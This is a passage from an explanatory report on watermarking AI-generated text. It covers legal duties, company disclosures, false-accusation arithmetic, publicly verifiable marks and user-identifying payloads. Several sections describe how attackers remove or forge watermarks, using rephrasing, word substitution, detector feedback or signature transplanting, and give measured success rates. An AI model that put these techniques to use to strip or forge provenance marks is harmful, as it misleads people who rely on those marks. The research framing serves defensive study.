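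Someone with a text of unknown origin may currently have to query each provider separately. OpenAI's public verification tool, for example, is not designed to recognise content from other companies, according to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images*. Measure 3.4 of the code deals with interoperability, meaning that different companies' marking and detection systems can work together, and sets a date of 2 February 2027. Combining detectors, however, raises the risk of false positives. If ten companies' detectors each have a false positive rate of 1 percent and err independently, an unmarked text has almost a 10 percent chance of setting off at least one of them. To offset this, a combined service would need a stricter threshold for each detector, which would make it miss more marked texts.

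### California's law

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), signed in 2024, also requires companies to provide a free public detector, but only for images, video and audio. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users and are publicly accessible in the state. Users must be able to upload content or link to it, and developers must be able to use the tool from other software through an API. The tool must report any provenance data it finds about the system that made the content, but must not reveal personal data.

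The law allows companies to impose reasonable limits on access in response to demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of their systems. This addresses the problem of attackers more explicitly than the EU code does, and it requires the company to point to an actual risk. A company that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

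The law was to take effect on 1 January 2026, but an October 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the date to 2 August 2026, the same day the EU's duty began. The law leaves out text, the case in which public access to a detector is hardest to provide, so it does not help a Californian who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay.

### What the companies disclose

All four companies with announced text watermarks have made their existence public. Anthropic marks text worldwide, because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the mark by region. OpenAI marks eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and lets API customers elsewhere switch the watermark on. The companies differ more in what else they disclose:

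| Company | Text: method | Text: detector | Text: published detection rates | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Named as a version of SynthID-Text | Eligible organisations, in a private preview | None in its announcement or help page | Signed metadata, with a free public checker |
| OpenAI | Technical report; code promised | Approved researchers and expert organisations | About 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, at a 1% false positive target | Signed metadata and SynthID watermark, with a public tool |
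| Google | Paper and code | Scoring software public, Gemini's keys secret; a portal for early testers since 2025 | Tests on research models | SynthID watermark, which the public can check through Gemini |
| Mistral | Described in detail, with proofs | Scoring method public, keys secret | 91–95% at 256 tokens, at a 0.1% false positive target | Not covered by its December announcement |

Anthropic and OpenAI both let the public check images but restrict access to their text detectors. Their stated reasons concern reliability more than security. Rijo reports that OpenAI kept its text detector off the public web, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives." OpenAI reviews applications for access case by case, and its detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark. Anthropic gives access to the expert groups listed in the EU code and to some businesses that need to check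 their own Claude outputs to comply with the law. It says it plans to expand access over time.

OpenAI's image tool shows that a large company can run a public detector despite the risk of attacks. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced the tool in May, and OpenAI added audio and an API in July. If the tool finds neither metadata nor a watermark, it draws no definite conclusion, because someone may have stripped the marks. The announcement gives no error rates, though the announcement of the classifier two years earlier did. A watermark detector, unlike a signature check, can flag unmarked content by chance, and the public would benefit from knowing how often this happens.

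Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that Aaronson, one of the inventors of text watermarking, was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools. That was on 2 December, the day the transition period for older systems ended.

### How much a positive result means

Readers can use OpenAI's figures for textGrain to work out how strongly a positive result suggests that a text is watermarked. At a target false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. After someone changed a quarter of the words, the detector found the watermark only 17 percent of the time.

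Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens each, of which 10 carry the watermark. The detector should find 8 of those 10, but it would also wrongly flag 1 percent of the 990 unmarked passages, or about 10. Fewer than half of the roughly 18 flagged passages would have come from the model.

In general, if a share π of the passages carry the mark, the detector finds a share *d* of those, and its false positive rate is *f*, the probability that a flagged passage is really marked is

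π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

The answer depends heavily on the base rate, π, which a teacher usually doesn't know. The table shows how the result for 1,000 passages changes in different circumstances.

| Circumstances | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 marked, *d* = 80%, *f* = 1% | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| 10 marked but heavily edited, *d* = 17%, *f* = 1% | 2 | 10 | 15% |
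| 500 marked, *d* = 80%, *f* = 1% | 400 | 5 | 99% |
| 10 marked, *d* = 93%, *f* = 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The last row uses roughly the rates that Mistral reports for its own detector. Most of the difference comes from lowering the false positive rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide from the American think tank Brookings, likewise concludes that a 1 percent rate is unlikely to be good enough for education. A company can lower the rate by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector will then miss more marked passages. The company can raise the threshold further for a long essay than for a short answer.

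A positive result from textGrain is weak evidence when it comes from checking everyone, but it strongly supports an existing suspicion about a particular passage. If the earlier evidence made it equally likely that the passage was marked or unmarked, a positive result raises the probability that it was marked to about 99 percent. This calculation assumes that the suspicion didn't come from another detector making a related mistake.

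A correct detection can also lead to a false accusation. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. A student who writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it could therefore get a positive result even though the ideas and argument are their own. The false positive rate doesn't include such cases, because the watermark is present.

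Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the watermark also flags text Claude has only proofread, which the law exempts from marking. The problem grows with the amount Claude changes. In the green-list scheme, if a model replaced 10 words in a human passage of 200 tokens and all 10 happened to be green, *z* would average only about 0.7. Anthropic also expects light proofreading to leave too little of the watermark to detect. Heavier editing is more likely to be detected, and the person who asked for it can't run the detector to check.

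### Accusations that people cannot test

Educational organisations are among the experts who can get access to a text detector, but students aren't. A university could therefore test a student's essay, get a positive result and start disciplinary proceedings, but the student could not repeat the test or try it on other essays. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that most people have no way to test for Claude's mark. Ball similarly complains that a company can comply with the law even if people who see marked content learn nothing from the mark.

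Others object to the marking itself. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), by Mike Masnick, compares the watermark to a badge of shame. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, replies that the watermark doesn't work that way, since a detector can only infer whether, or perhaps how much, someone used Claude. This describes the statistics correctly, but is less reassuring to someone whose employer or teacher treats any sign of AI as misconduct. Restricting the detector also makes it harder to show the accuser that the inference is weak.

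Opening the detector to everyone would let accused people check for themselves, but it would also let many more people make accusations. Teachers, employers and strangers online could run any text through it, and most would not know the base rate of AI-written text. OpenAI's worry about the total number of errors is therefore a serious argument against an open text detector at its present accuracy. The same argument applies to universities with expert access, since a large one may check tens of thousands of essays a year.

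Independent researchers can send as many requests as they like, so they could measure the detector's false positive rate without the key by submitting 10,000 essays written before the first chatbots. At a rate of 1 percent, the detector should report about 100 of them as marked, give or take 20, so a rate of 2 percent would be obvious. Researchers could also test repetitive writing, legal boilerplate and texts full of quotations, where errors in the statistics are most likely. An accused student could then cite a measured error rate for essays like theirs instead of relying on the company's target.

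An average error rate still doesn't show whether the detector was wrong about a particular essay. To check that, an accused student needs the exact text the university submitted, the signed result, the score or *p*-value if the detector gives one, and a second test by someone the university didn't choose. The EU code provides for the signed result, but Measures 2.1 to 2.3 don't give the student a right to the rest. Universities that use the detector could give students this material even if the detector stayed closed to the public. A second test on the same text will usually repeat any error in the first, so drafts and version histories, which can show who wrote the essay, may be better evidence.

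## Marks that anyone can verify

The text detectors that AI companies now use need the same secret key that creates the mark, so a company can't give its detector to accused students or anyone else. A publicly verifiable mark avoids this problem because the company creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with a public key that can't be used to make new marks. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, give two more reasons for public verification. Someone who needs to know whether an AI wrote a medical summary may not want to send it to an AI company. And if a court asks whether a company's model produced a harmful text, the company shouldn't be the only one able to answer.

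Images already carry marks that anyone can verify. Text is harder to mark this way because researchers have to hide the signature in the wording, where it takes up a lot of text and breaks easily.

### Signed metadata under the C2PA standard

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes the leading standard for signed metadata. A tool that follows the standard attaches a record called a manifest to each file. If an image generator makes a picture of a flood, its software does the following:

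1. It writes statements about the picture, such as which tool made it and that the tool used AI.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, which would be different if even one bit of the picture changed, and adds it to the statements.
3. It signs the statements with the company's private key and stores them in the file with the signature and the company's certificate.

The certificate is necessary because a signature alone shows only that somebody held a particular private key. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks the identity of applicants, signs a statement that the matching public key belongs to the company. The reader's software has a trust list of the authorities it accepts. It checks the authority's signature on the certificate and the company's signature on the manifest, then recomputes the hash of the picture. A forger can easily create a key and a certificate in the company's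 name, but no authority on the list will have signed that certificate. Web browsers recognise a bank's website in much the same way.

Checking these signatures doesn't require a secret detector. It does give some power to whoever maintains the trust list, since most readers will distrust a valid signature from an unlisted source. A leaked signing key does less damage than a leaked watermark key, because the issuing authority can revoke the certificate and a trusted time stamp can show which signatures came before the leak.

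If every check succeeds, the reader learns that the company signed these statements and that the picture hasn't changed since, but not whether the statements are true. For example, a camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated flood.

The weakness of C2PA is that the manifest is separate from the picture itself. A screenshot leaves it behind, and many websites drop it when they process an upload. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) calls detaching a manifest trivial. Doing so doesn't require breaking the cryptography, and the result looks like the many pictures that never had a manifest. The paper also describes a possible remedy called soft binding, which uses a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture to find a stored copy of the manifest. The link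 is then only as trustworthy as the watermark or fingerprint, which someone may be able to remove or imitate.

A signature can also go into the picture itself. A digital image stores each colour value as a number from 0 to 255, and nobody can see a difference of 1. Fairoze and colleagues describe a scheme that leaves out the last binary digit of each value, hashes the rest, signs the hash, and writes the signature into the last digits. Changing a value from 200 to 201 doesn't change the hash, so the signature remains valid after it is added. Removing the metadata doesn't affect this signature, but saving the picture in a compressed format will usually destroy it.

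Text copied from a chat window has no file to hold a manifest and no spare digits in which to hide a mark. But a model can usually choose between several suitable words, so its word choices can hold the mark instead.

### Hiding a signature in the choice of words

The text scheme that Fairoze and colleagues published in 2023 makes the model's wording spell out a signature. In its most compact tested version, it works as follows:

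1. The model writes an opening of 16 characters in the ordinary way.
2. The software hashes the opening and signs the hash with the private key. The signature is 328 bits long.
3. The software adds 32 bits of error correction and scrambles the result with a second hash of the opening, so that the 360 bits look random.
4. The model suggests the next 16 characters. The software hashes them to get two bits, and keeps the suggestion if these match the next two bits of the scrambled signature. Otherwise it asks for another suggestion. One in four will match on average.
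5. The software repeats the fourth step until the text contains all 360 bits. It can then start again with a new opening.

A reader's software hashes each block of 16 characters to recover the bits, unscrambles them and corrects any errors. It then uses the public key to check the signature against the opening. If the signature's starting position is unknown, the software tries every position. It doesn't need the model or the prompt. When the starting position was known, detection took about a hundredth of a second.

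The watermark needs error correction because sometimes only one next word is likely. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certainly "Rex", and sampling again won't change its hash. The software therefore stops after a set number of attempts, keeps the closest match and moves on. The error-correcting code can repair two such errors.

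The mark proposed by Fairoze and colleagues offers little protection against later editing. Each block's hash also depends on all the blocks before it, so changing one letter near the beginning disrupts nearly all of the mark after that point. They accept this, and promise detection only if a long enough stretch of the text stays exactly as the model wrote it.

The dependence between blocks makes one kind of forgery harder, because an attacker can't replace a block in the middle without disrupting the later ones. But the signature covers only the first 16 characters, the length of "The President of". The proof guarantees only that any text that passes the check shares a stretch of that length with something the model wrote. An attacker could get the model to write a marked answer with a chosen opening, extract the signature with the public key, and hide it in a different text with the same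 first 16 characters. This takes about four suggestions per block from any language model, and no private key. Signing a longer opening strengthens the guarantee, as Fairoze and colleagues point out, and a company would need to do so if it wanted to use the mark as evidence.

The mark didn't noticeably harm the writing. GPT-4 Turbo scored texts generated by four methods, two without a watermark, and no method was clearly better than the others.

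### How much text one signature needs

At two bits per block, 360 bits need 180 blocks of 16 characters, or 2,880 characters. The opening brings the total to 2,896 characters, or about 480 English words. Error correction accounts for 256 of those characters. Fairoze and colleagues report slightly more than 1,000 tokens in practice.

An excerpt may have to be twice as long, about 5,800 characters, because it could start just after one signature begins and would then have to include all of the next one.

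Putting more bits into each block shortens the text needed to hold the mark but requires more computation. With *b* bits per block, a random suggestion matches once in 2^*b* attempts on average, so the model has to generate about 2^*b* times as much text as it keeps. The table leaves out the opening of the text. Fairoze and colleagues tested one and two bits per block, and the other rows follow from their formula.

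| Bits per block | Blocks | Characters in the finished text | Characters the model generates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 5,760 | 11,520 |
| 2 | 180 | 2,880 | 11,520 |
| 4 | 90 | 1,440 | 23,040 |
| 8 | 45 | 720 | 184,320 |

Embedding two bits in every 16 characters instead of one halves the length of the text for the same amount of work. Eight bits would fit a signature into about 120 words, but the model would need hundreds of plausible ways to write every 16 characters, and ordinary prose seldom allows that many. The method could suit reports and long articles, but it can't mark a short chat answer, whereas secret-key watermarks can often be detected in 200 tokens.

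### Pseudorandom codes

In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) looked for a mark that looks like random word choice but survives many edits. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can still read it if noise changes some of the bits. This redundancy normally creates a visible pattern, but in a pseudorandom code the encoded message, or codeword, looks like a series of coin tosses to anyone without the decoding key.

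The software uses a codeword in place of the random numbers that choose the model's words. In a simplified case, the model writes in bits and gives the next bit a 30 percent chance of being 1. If the codeword has a 1 in that position, the software raises the chance to 60 percent, and if it has a 0, the software lowers the chance to zero. The codeword's 1s and 0s are equally common, so the average stays at 30 percent. The finished text is a noisy copy of the codeword.

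The decoding key is a list of small groups of positions. Apart from some noise that the encoder adds, each group in a codeword contains an even number of 1s. In unmarked text, only about half the groups do. If edits and other noise flip a share *e* of the bits, a group of *t* positions has an even number of 1s with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2*e*)^*t* / 2.

With five positions per group and 20 percent of the bits flipped, each group has a 53.9 percent chance of being even. Out of 10,000 groups, about 5,390 would be even, compared with about 5,000 in unmarked text, where the standard deviation is only 50. If 30 percent of the bits were flipped, the surplus would be about 50 groups, which could easily be chance. Smaller groups would tolerate more noise, but an attacker could find them by trying all combinations. Christ and Gunn therefore let the group size grow slowly with the length of the codeword.

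They prove that their watermark survives when any fixed share of the bits, as long as it is below half, is replaced at random. With a further assumption about how varied the text is, it also survives random deletions. But real attackers don't edit at random, and they may learn from the detector's answers. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that a watermark can withstand an attacker with access to the detector only if its code can withstand an attacker with access to the decoder. An open detector therefore needs a stronger code than a closed one.

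### Two detectors for two purposes

Christ and Gunn also make each new codeword carry a signature on everything the model has written so far in that answer. Two detectors can then be used on the same text. The first checks only for traces of a codeword and tolerates edits, so a teacher could use it when they suspect that a student used the model. The second recovers the signature, checks it with a public key and returns the exact passage that the model signed. Someone who finds a harmful post could use it to check whether the model wrote the post word for word.

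One public detector was deliberately designed to reject edited text. Suppose a model writes "The drug is now safe for children" and somebody changes one letter to make it "The drug is not safe for children". A detector that tolerates small edits will accept both sentences. A detector that checks a signature on the exact wording will reject the altered sentence, but it will also reject text in which someone has only corrected a typing error. A single yes-or-no result therefore can't both catch small changes like this one and tolerate harmless corrections.

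In Christ and Gunn's construction, the two detectors share a decoding key, which is part of the public key because readers need it to recover the signature. The same key also creates codewords, so anyone who can check the signature can also run the edit-tolerant detector and write new text that it accepts, but they still can't forge the signature. A company that published this key should stop treating a positive result from the edit-tolerant detector as evidence that its model wrote the text.

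In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) partly get around the conflict by having the detector return the original wording. Their software divides the text into blocks and hides in each one a signature on a special kind of hash of the block before it. An ordinary hash changes completely when one letter changes, but this one lets a reader work out whether a second text differs from the original in only a few places, and where. A reader with the altered sentence about the drug would recover the word "now" and could see how someone had changed the sentence. A teacher could likewise compare a student's essay with the AI text behind it before deciding whether the student had broken any rule.

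Lin and colleagues prove that nobody can feasibly forge such a mark on text that is far from the model's real output. Their concrete version handles only substitutions, because adding or deleting a word shifts the rest of the text out of line with its blocks. The public-key version also tolerates a smaller share of changes than the secret-key version. The design is promising but still far from usable in a chatbot.

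Image marks face a similar obstacle. Fairoze and colleagues proved in 2025 that an image mark can resist forgery, survive ordinary processing and allow public checking if certain components exist. Their scheme signs an embedding, a list of numbers that describes what the picture looks like and barely changes when someone crops or compresses it. But attackers can make the best current embedding models produce nearly the same numbers for two different pictures, and could then move a genuine signature from one to the other. The attack was somewhat harder against better models, so the problem may ease as models improve.

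### Proving what a secret detector found

A company could keep its key secret and still prove that it ran its detector correctly. It could do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company first publishes a code that commits it to one key. It can then prove that the detector, run with that key, found 130 green tokens in a 200-token passage, without revealing the key.

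In *PVMark*, Duan, Xiang and Zhang (2025) built proofs of this kind for existing secret-key watermarks. They had to translate each part of the detector's calculation, such as generating the keyed random numbers and counting the matches, into a form that a proof can cover. They report that the proofs leave the watermark's performance unchanged and are efficient enough to use. *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) applies the idea to generated software, so that a model's owner can prove to a legal arbitrator that a piece of code carries the owner's mark, with no more than a stated share of wrong bits, without revealing the mark.

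These proofs stop a company from lying about a result, but it can still refuse to run the test, and the reader may have to show the company the text.

Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, designed a system that also hides the text from the company. It uses a green-list watermark, and the detector works in four steps:

1. Before using a key, the company publishes a signed record that fixes the matching public key and the exact rules of the test.
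2. The reader's software lists every combination of a token and the few tokens before it, and disguises each one with a random number.
3. The company's server applies its key to the disguised items and returns the results with a proof that it used the key in the record.
4. The reader's software removes the disguise, finds out which tokens are green and calculates the result.

To disguise a combination, represented by a number *h*, the reader picks a random number *r* and sends *h*^*r* to the server. The server raises this to the power *k*, the company's key, and returns *h*^(*rk*). The reader takes the *r*-th root to get *h*^*k*, which determines the colour. Because *h*^*r* looks random, the company learns how many combinations the text contains, but nothing more about the wording.

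With a target false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, VOW detected 99.4 percent of marked passages of 200 tokens. It wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked texts, against the ten that the target allows. These figures are much better than those OpenAI reports for its text watermark, but green lists are easier to detect partly because they change the model's probabilities, which OpenAI's method leaves unchanged on average. Luan and colleagues describe the computing overhead as practical. Paraphrasing substantially weakened every watermark they tested.

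A university that used VOW would have a record that anyone with the essay could check later, without the key or the company's help. An accused student could give the record to an expert of their choice. The drawback is that the reader learns the colour of every token. Luan and colleagues used this information to assemble texts that passed the test for all three green-list detectors they examined. The company can limit the number of requests, but it can't spot a suspicious text because the server can't read what it is processing.

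*DHMark* (2026) describes a mark that readers can verify with only a public key and an entry in a public registry, without using the company's server. Software labels each possible token in a way that anyone can check with this key. But somebody has to keep the registry available and trustworthy.

### Releasing half of a watermark

Companies may not need a new kind of mark to make their detectors public. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much different amounts of feedback help an attacker. The team, from Meta and the University of Maryland, tested Aaronson's scheme and green lists, each with one key and with two. The table gives the range of success rates across the four versions.

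| What the detector reveals | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by changing 10% of words | Forgery by rephrasing | Forgery by changing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–95% | 2–34% | 0–0.4% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Yes or no | 81–99% | 2–40% | 0.3–1.1% | 0.1–0.5% |
| A score for every token | 99.5–100% | 16–99% | 6–79% | 1–56% |

When attackers could get a yes-or-no answer from the detector, their success rate at removing the mark by rephrasing rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, mostly because they knew when to stop. Forgery still succeeded only around 1 percent of the time or less. Access to a score for every token greatly helped both removal and forgery. Reporting an overall *p*-value is nearly as risky, because an attacker can find a token's score by comparing the *p*-value with and without that token.

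The result for yes-or-no detectors is encouraging but incomplete, because the forgers in these experiments started from human-written text. Starting from a genuine marked answer and testing one word at a time could work better. That attack would take many queries, so a company would still have to limit them.

Milis and colleagues also propose releasing part of the watermark as software. Meta's watermark, TextSeal, already uses one of two keys, picked at random, to choose each token. Meta could publish one key and keep the other secret. Anyone could then test a text on their own computer, and other companies could build the test into their detectors.

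The secret half helps the company detect tampering. In an untouched text, the two keys should give similar scores. An attacker who uses the published key to forge or remove the mark changes the public score much more than the private one. To judge whether a gap is suspicious, the company calculates the difference between the two scores for each token, randomly flips the signs of these differences many times, and checks how often this produces a gap at least as large.

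This works less well against an attacker who knows about the comparison and stops before the gap gets too wide. Such attackers fooled the public detector almost every time by replacing words in human-written answers. At their most successful setting, 45 percent of these forgeries also passed both of the company's private tests, compared with at most 6 percent of forgeries made by rephrasing. Careful rephrasing removed the mark in up to 99 percent of cases, compared with 81 percent for ordinary paraphrasing without a detector. Milis and colleagues describe the company's added risk as bounded, which is fair, but a 45 percent forgery rate is too high to treat the public result as proof of who wrote a text.

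Splitting the mark between two keys also makes it harder to detect. In a passage of 200 tokens where every choice is between two equally likely words, Aaronson's scheme with a single key gives a score seven standard deviations above that of unmarked text. With two keys, the public score would be 3.5 standard deviations above, and the company's combined score would be 5. The public would need a passage about four times as long to get evidence as strong as a single key gives.

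### Necessity or stage

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), an independent expert's study for the European Commission, found no method that meets all the requirements of the AI Act. The study, published in May 2026, compares watermarks, signed metadata, logs of a model's outputs, marks built into a model's structure, and detectors that look for the style of AI text. All five can meet the accessibility requirement, which Puccetti defines as how easily people can check a mark and understand the result. They differ in robustness, and no mark is both hard to remove and hard to forge.

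A high rating for accessibility doesn't mean that the public can verify a mark independently. A company website that clearly explains each result could earn that rating even if nobody outside the company could check its answers. But the rating does suggest that accessibility and robustness don't directly conflict. The conflict is between surviving edits and resisting forgery, and keeping the detector closed doesn't resolve it.

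Puccetti recommends both metadata and watermarks for general-purpose text, and metadata for sensitive documents such as medical ones. Even with both, an attacker can strip the signed metadata and change the meaning of the text while leaving the watermark in place. Puccetti also suggests a central public verifier that would check for signed metadata first and then send the text to each participating company's detector. This would let the public check text without any company releasing its key.

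Today's text watermarks need a secret key, because no known mark can fit in a chat answer, survive ordinary editing and let anyone check it without also helping forgers, all at once. Keeping the public from querying the detector is better treated as temporary. Measurements by Milis and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no service with limits on queries would add little to what attackers can already do, and the EU transparency code allows companies to restrict text detectors only while the detectors remain unreliable. The risk of false accusations is still a good reason to delay public access, especially for short passages. A company could address that risk by opening the service only for long texts at first, with a strict threshold and a published error rate.

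## Anonymity, consent and undisclosed marks

The text watermarks that companies have announced identify a model. A watermark could also identify the person who used the model, if its payload held an account number that the company could look up. This matters most to people who publish anonymously. They may be comfortable with readers learning that Claude helped with a pamphlet but object strongly to Anthropic being able to trace the pamphlet to them.

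### Fitting an account number into a text

A multi-bit watermark uses its payload to decide which words the software favours. In a simple version based on green lists, the software uses the key to split the vocabulary into two halves at each step, then favours one half to write a 0 and the other to write a 1. Each extra bit doubles the number of users the payload can tell apart, from about 537 million with 29 bits to about 1.07 billion with 30.

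Reading the number takes far more text than detecting the mark. Suppose 65 percent of tokens fall in the favoured half, as in the earlier green-list example, and each bit has its own group of tokens. A group of 75 tokens gives the right bit about 99.7 percent of the time, so all 30 bits are right in about 90 percent of passages. Reading all 30 bits therefore takes 2,250 tokens, or roughly 1,700 English words.

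Better coding greatly shortens the text needed to carry an identifier. In February 2026, *ArcMark* (2026) reported that existing methods could reliably carry only a few bits in hundreds of tokens. By September, *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had combined error correction with a way of putting several bits into each token. It recovered 32-bit messages from 89.8 percent of 200-token passages, compared with 20.8 percent for an earlier scheme. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) tested payloads of up to 64 bits and gave user IDs and timestamps as examples of possible contents. An account number can therefore fit into about 150 words, at least in laboratory tests on unedited text.

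A misread number can do more harm than a missed mark. If a billion users are each assigned a different 30-bit number, about 93 percent of the possible numbers are taken, so a number misread by one bit will usually match the wrong person. With 40-bit numbers, only about one in 1,100 would be taken, and most misread numbers would match nobody.

A company can also identify users without a payload, by giving each customer a separate key and later checking which key matches a text (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). As with Mistral's keyrings, the detector needs a longer text as the number of keys grows. The table gives the length at which an average marked passage reaches the threshold. It again assumes that 65 percent of tokens are green, and allows a 1 percent chance of a false match over all the keys together.

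| What an investigator wants to know | Keys to test | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did this company's model write the text? | 1 | 60 |
| Which of 100 suspects asked for it? | 100 | 155 |
| Which of a billion users asked for it? | 1,000,000,000 | 500 |

An employer looking for a leaker usually has a list of suspects already, and would need little more than a paragraph.

### Checking what a mark contains

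Anthropic promises that neither Claude's watermark nor its signed metadata identifies anyone. The published SynthID-Text method has no payload, but a company using it can arrange the keys however it likes.

Nemecek and colleagues sorted the promises and complaints about Claude's watermark by what it would take to settle them. Anyone can inspect the text to check the promise that it contains no hidden characters, and so far that promise has held up. To test whether the watermark harms Claude's writing, outsiders would need text from the same model with the watermark on and off. Whether the watermark identifies users depends on how Anthropic assigns its keys. Nemecek and colleagues argue that no outside experiment can reveal this, so neither critics nor the company can prove whether Anthropic tracks users.

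An independent auditor with access to the company's systems could settle this. Nemecek and colleagues would have the auditor examine how many keys exist, whether customers share them, how the company replaces them and who holds them. The auditor should also read the code that picks a key for each request, to see whether it uses account data, and find out which records link outputs to accounts.

Reading documents and code on one day would not be enough, because a company can change its keys overnight. The auditor could also open ordinary accounts without telling the company, collect text from them, and test it on the company's servers. If the same keys matched the text from every account equally well, that would be good evidence that the company was not using a separate key for each user. The company would not have to publish any key or let one leave its premises.

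No organisation is yet accredited to do such an audit, and existing proposals mostly concern accuracy. *Watermarking* proposes a certificate before release, signed detector reports and later recalibration. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) proposes that the provider let a certified auditor generate text with the watermark on and off, and that the auditor judge which sample a disputed text resembles more. The auditor never sees the key, which protects the key from leaks, but the audit does not show how the company assigns keys.

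### The case for anonymity

American law protects unsigned political writing from the government. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state's elections commission fined her $100 under a law against anonymous campaign literature. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck the law down, finding that Ohio's interest in preventing fraud did not justify so broad a ban.

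The ruling in *McIntyre* restrains only governments. A law requiring AI companies to embed user ID numbers in text would be open to challenge under it, but a company that did so voluntarily would not violate the First Amendment. The EU AI Act requires marks that show content is artificial, but doesn't require them to identify who requested it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies directly to companies. It treats information about an identifiable person as personal data, including an account number if somebody holds the list that links it to a name. A company that put such numbers in its outputs would need a lawful basis and a specific purpose, and would have to tell its users. A secret user mark would be very hard to reconcile with these duties, which largely don't apply to a mark that identifies only the model.

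User marks pose a particular risk to journalists' sources. An employee who leaks a memo might ask a chatbot to reword it so that colleagues won't recognise the style. If the chatbot added a user mark, the mark would be much stronger evidence of who leaked the memo than the employee's writing style. In *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had violated a journalist's freedom of expression by ordering him to reveal a source. An investigator who could read an account number in the published text would not need to ask the journalist.

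WITNESS, an organisation that helps people film human rights abuses, has argued that provenance systems should record how people made a piece of content without requiring them to reveal who they are. EFF, which opposed the printer dots for similar reasons, argued in 2024 that AI watermarks would do little to stop disinformation, because people who set out to deceive can remove them or use an unmarked model. If that is right, user numbers embedded in watermarks would mostly expose people who had not tried to hide.

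### Accountability without a user number

The main argument for user marks is that they would help companies trace fraud and abuse. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) describes a provider that traces misuse by marking each output with information such as a user identifier. A scam victim could then give the message to the police, and the company could read the identifier and close the account.

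A company that stores its users' chats can often find the account that generated a text by searching the chats for it. Rewording the text makes the search harder, but it also damages the watermark. A user number in the watermark is therefore most useful for tracing when the company has deleted its records or promised not to keep them, which is also when users have most reason to think they are anonymous.

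A mark without a payload therefore protects anonymity only if the company also limits its logs. It could delete chats after a short period and search the remaining ones for a particular text only under a court order. If a watermark contains account numbers, deleting the list that links them to names would be a weaker safeguard. Texts by the same user would still share a number, so identifying the author of one would identify the author of all. Even a timestamp can help identify someone, as it did with the copy shop's printer. Twenty bits can number every minute for almost two years, and a company with logs could look up who was using the model at that minute.

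For public chatbots, it seems better to use a mark that identifies only the model, keep logs for a short time, and require a court order to access them. Some abusers would escape once the logs were deleted. But if the mark included a number identifying the user, the company couldn't remove it from copies people had already made.

Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, go further and weaken the mark so that even the key holder learns little from one text. A distortion-free watermark doesn't offer this protection, because it looks ordinary only to people without the key. Han and Hashimoto adapt a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions, in which each person adds some randomness to their answer. Their software works as follows:

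1. The model writes a complete answer, and a keyed hash of the whole text labels it green or red, with equal probability.
2. If the answer is green, the software returns it.
3. If it is red, the software returns it with probability *e*^(−ε) and otherwise asks the model for another answer.

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the mark. With ε = 1, about 73 percent of marked texts are green, against 50 percent of other texts. If a teacher thinks an essay is equally likely to be marked or unmarked, a green result raises the probability that it is marked to only 59 percent. But in a collection of 2,000 texts of which 40 percent are marked, about 1,185 should be green, compared with 1,000 if none were marked, and an analyst can estimate the marked share from the surplus. In Han and Hashimoto's tests on web text, 90 percent of such estimates fell within about 7 percentage points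 of the true share.

This scheme would suit a journal that wants to know how many of its submissions involve AI. The model has to write fewer than 1.5 answers on average for each one it returns. However, changing a single word gives the text a new random colour, and a user's privacy weakens as their marked texts accumulate. Among 100 marked texts by one person, about 73 would be green, more than four standard deviations above chance. The scheme would also be hard to reconcile with the EU's rule that individual outputs must be detectable.

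### Looking for a mark without the key

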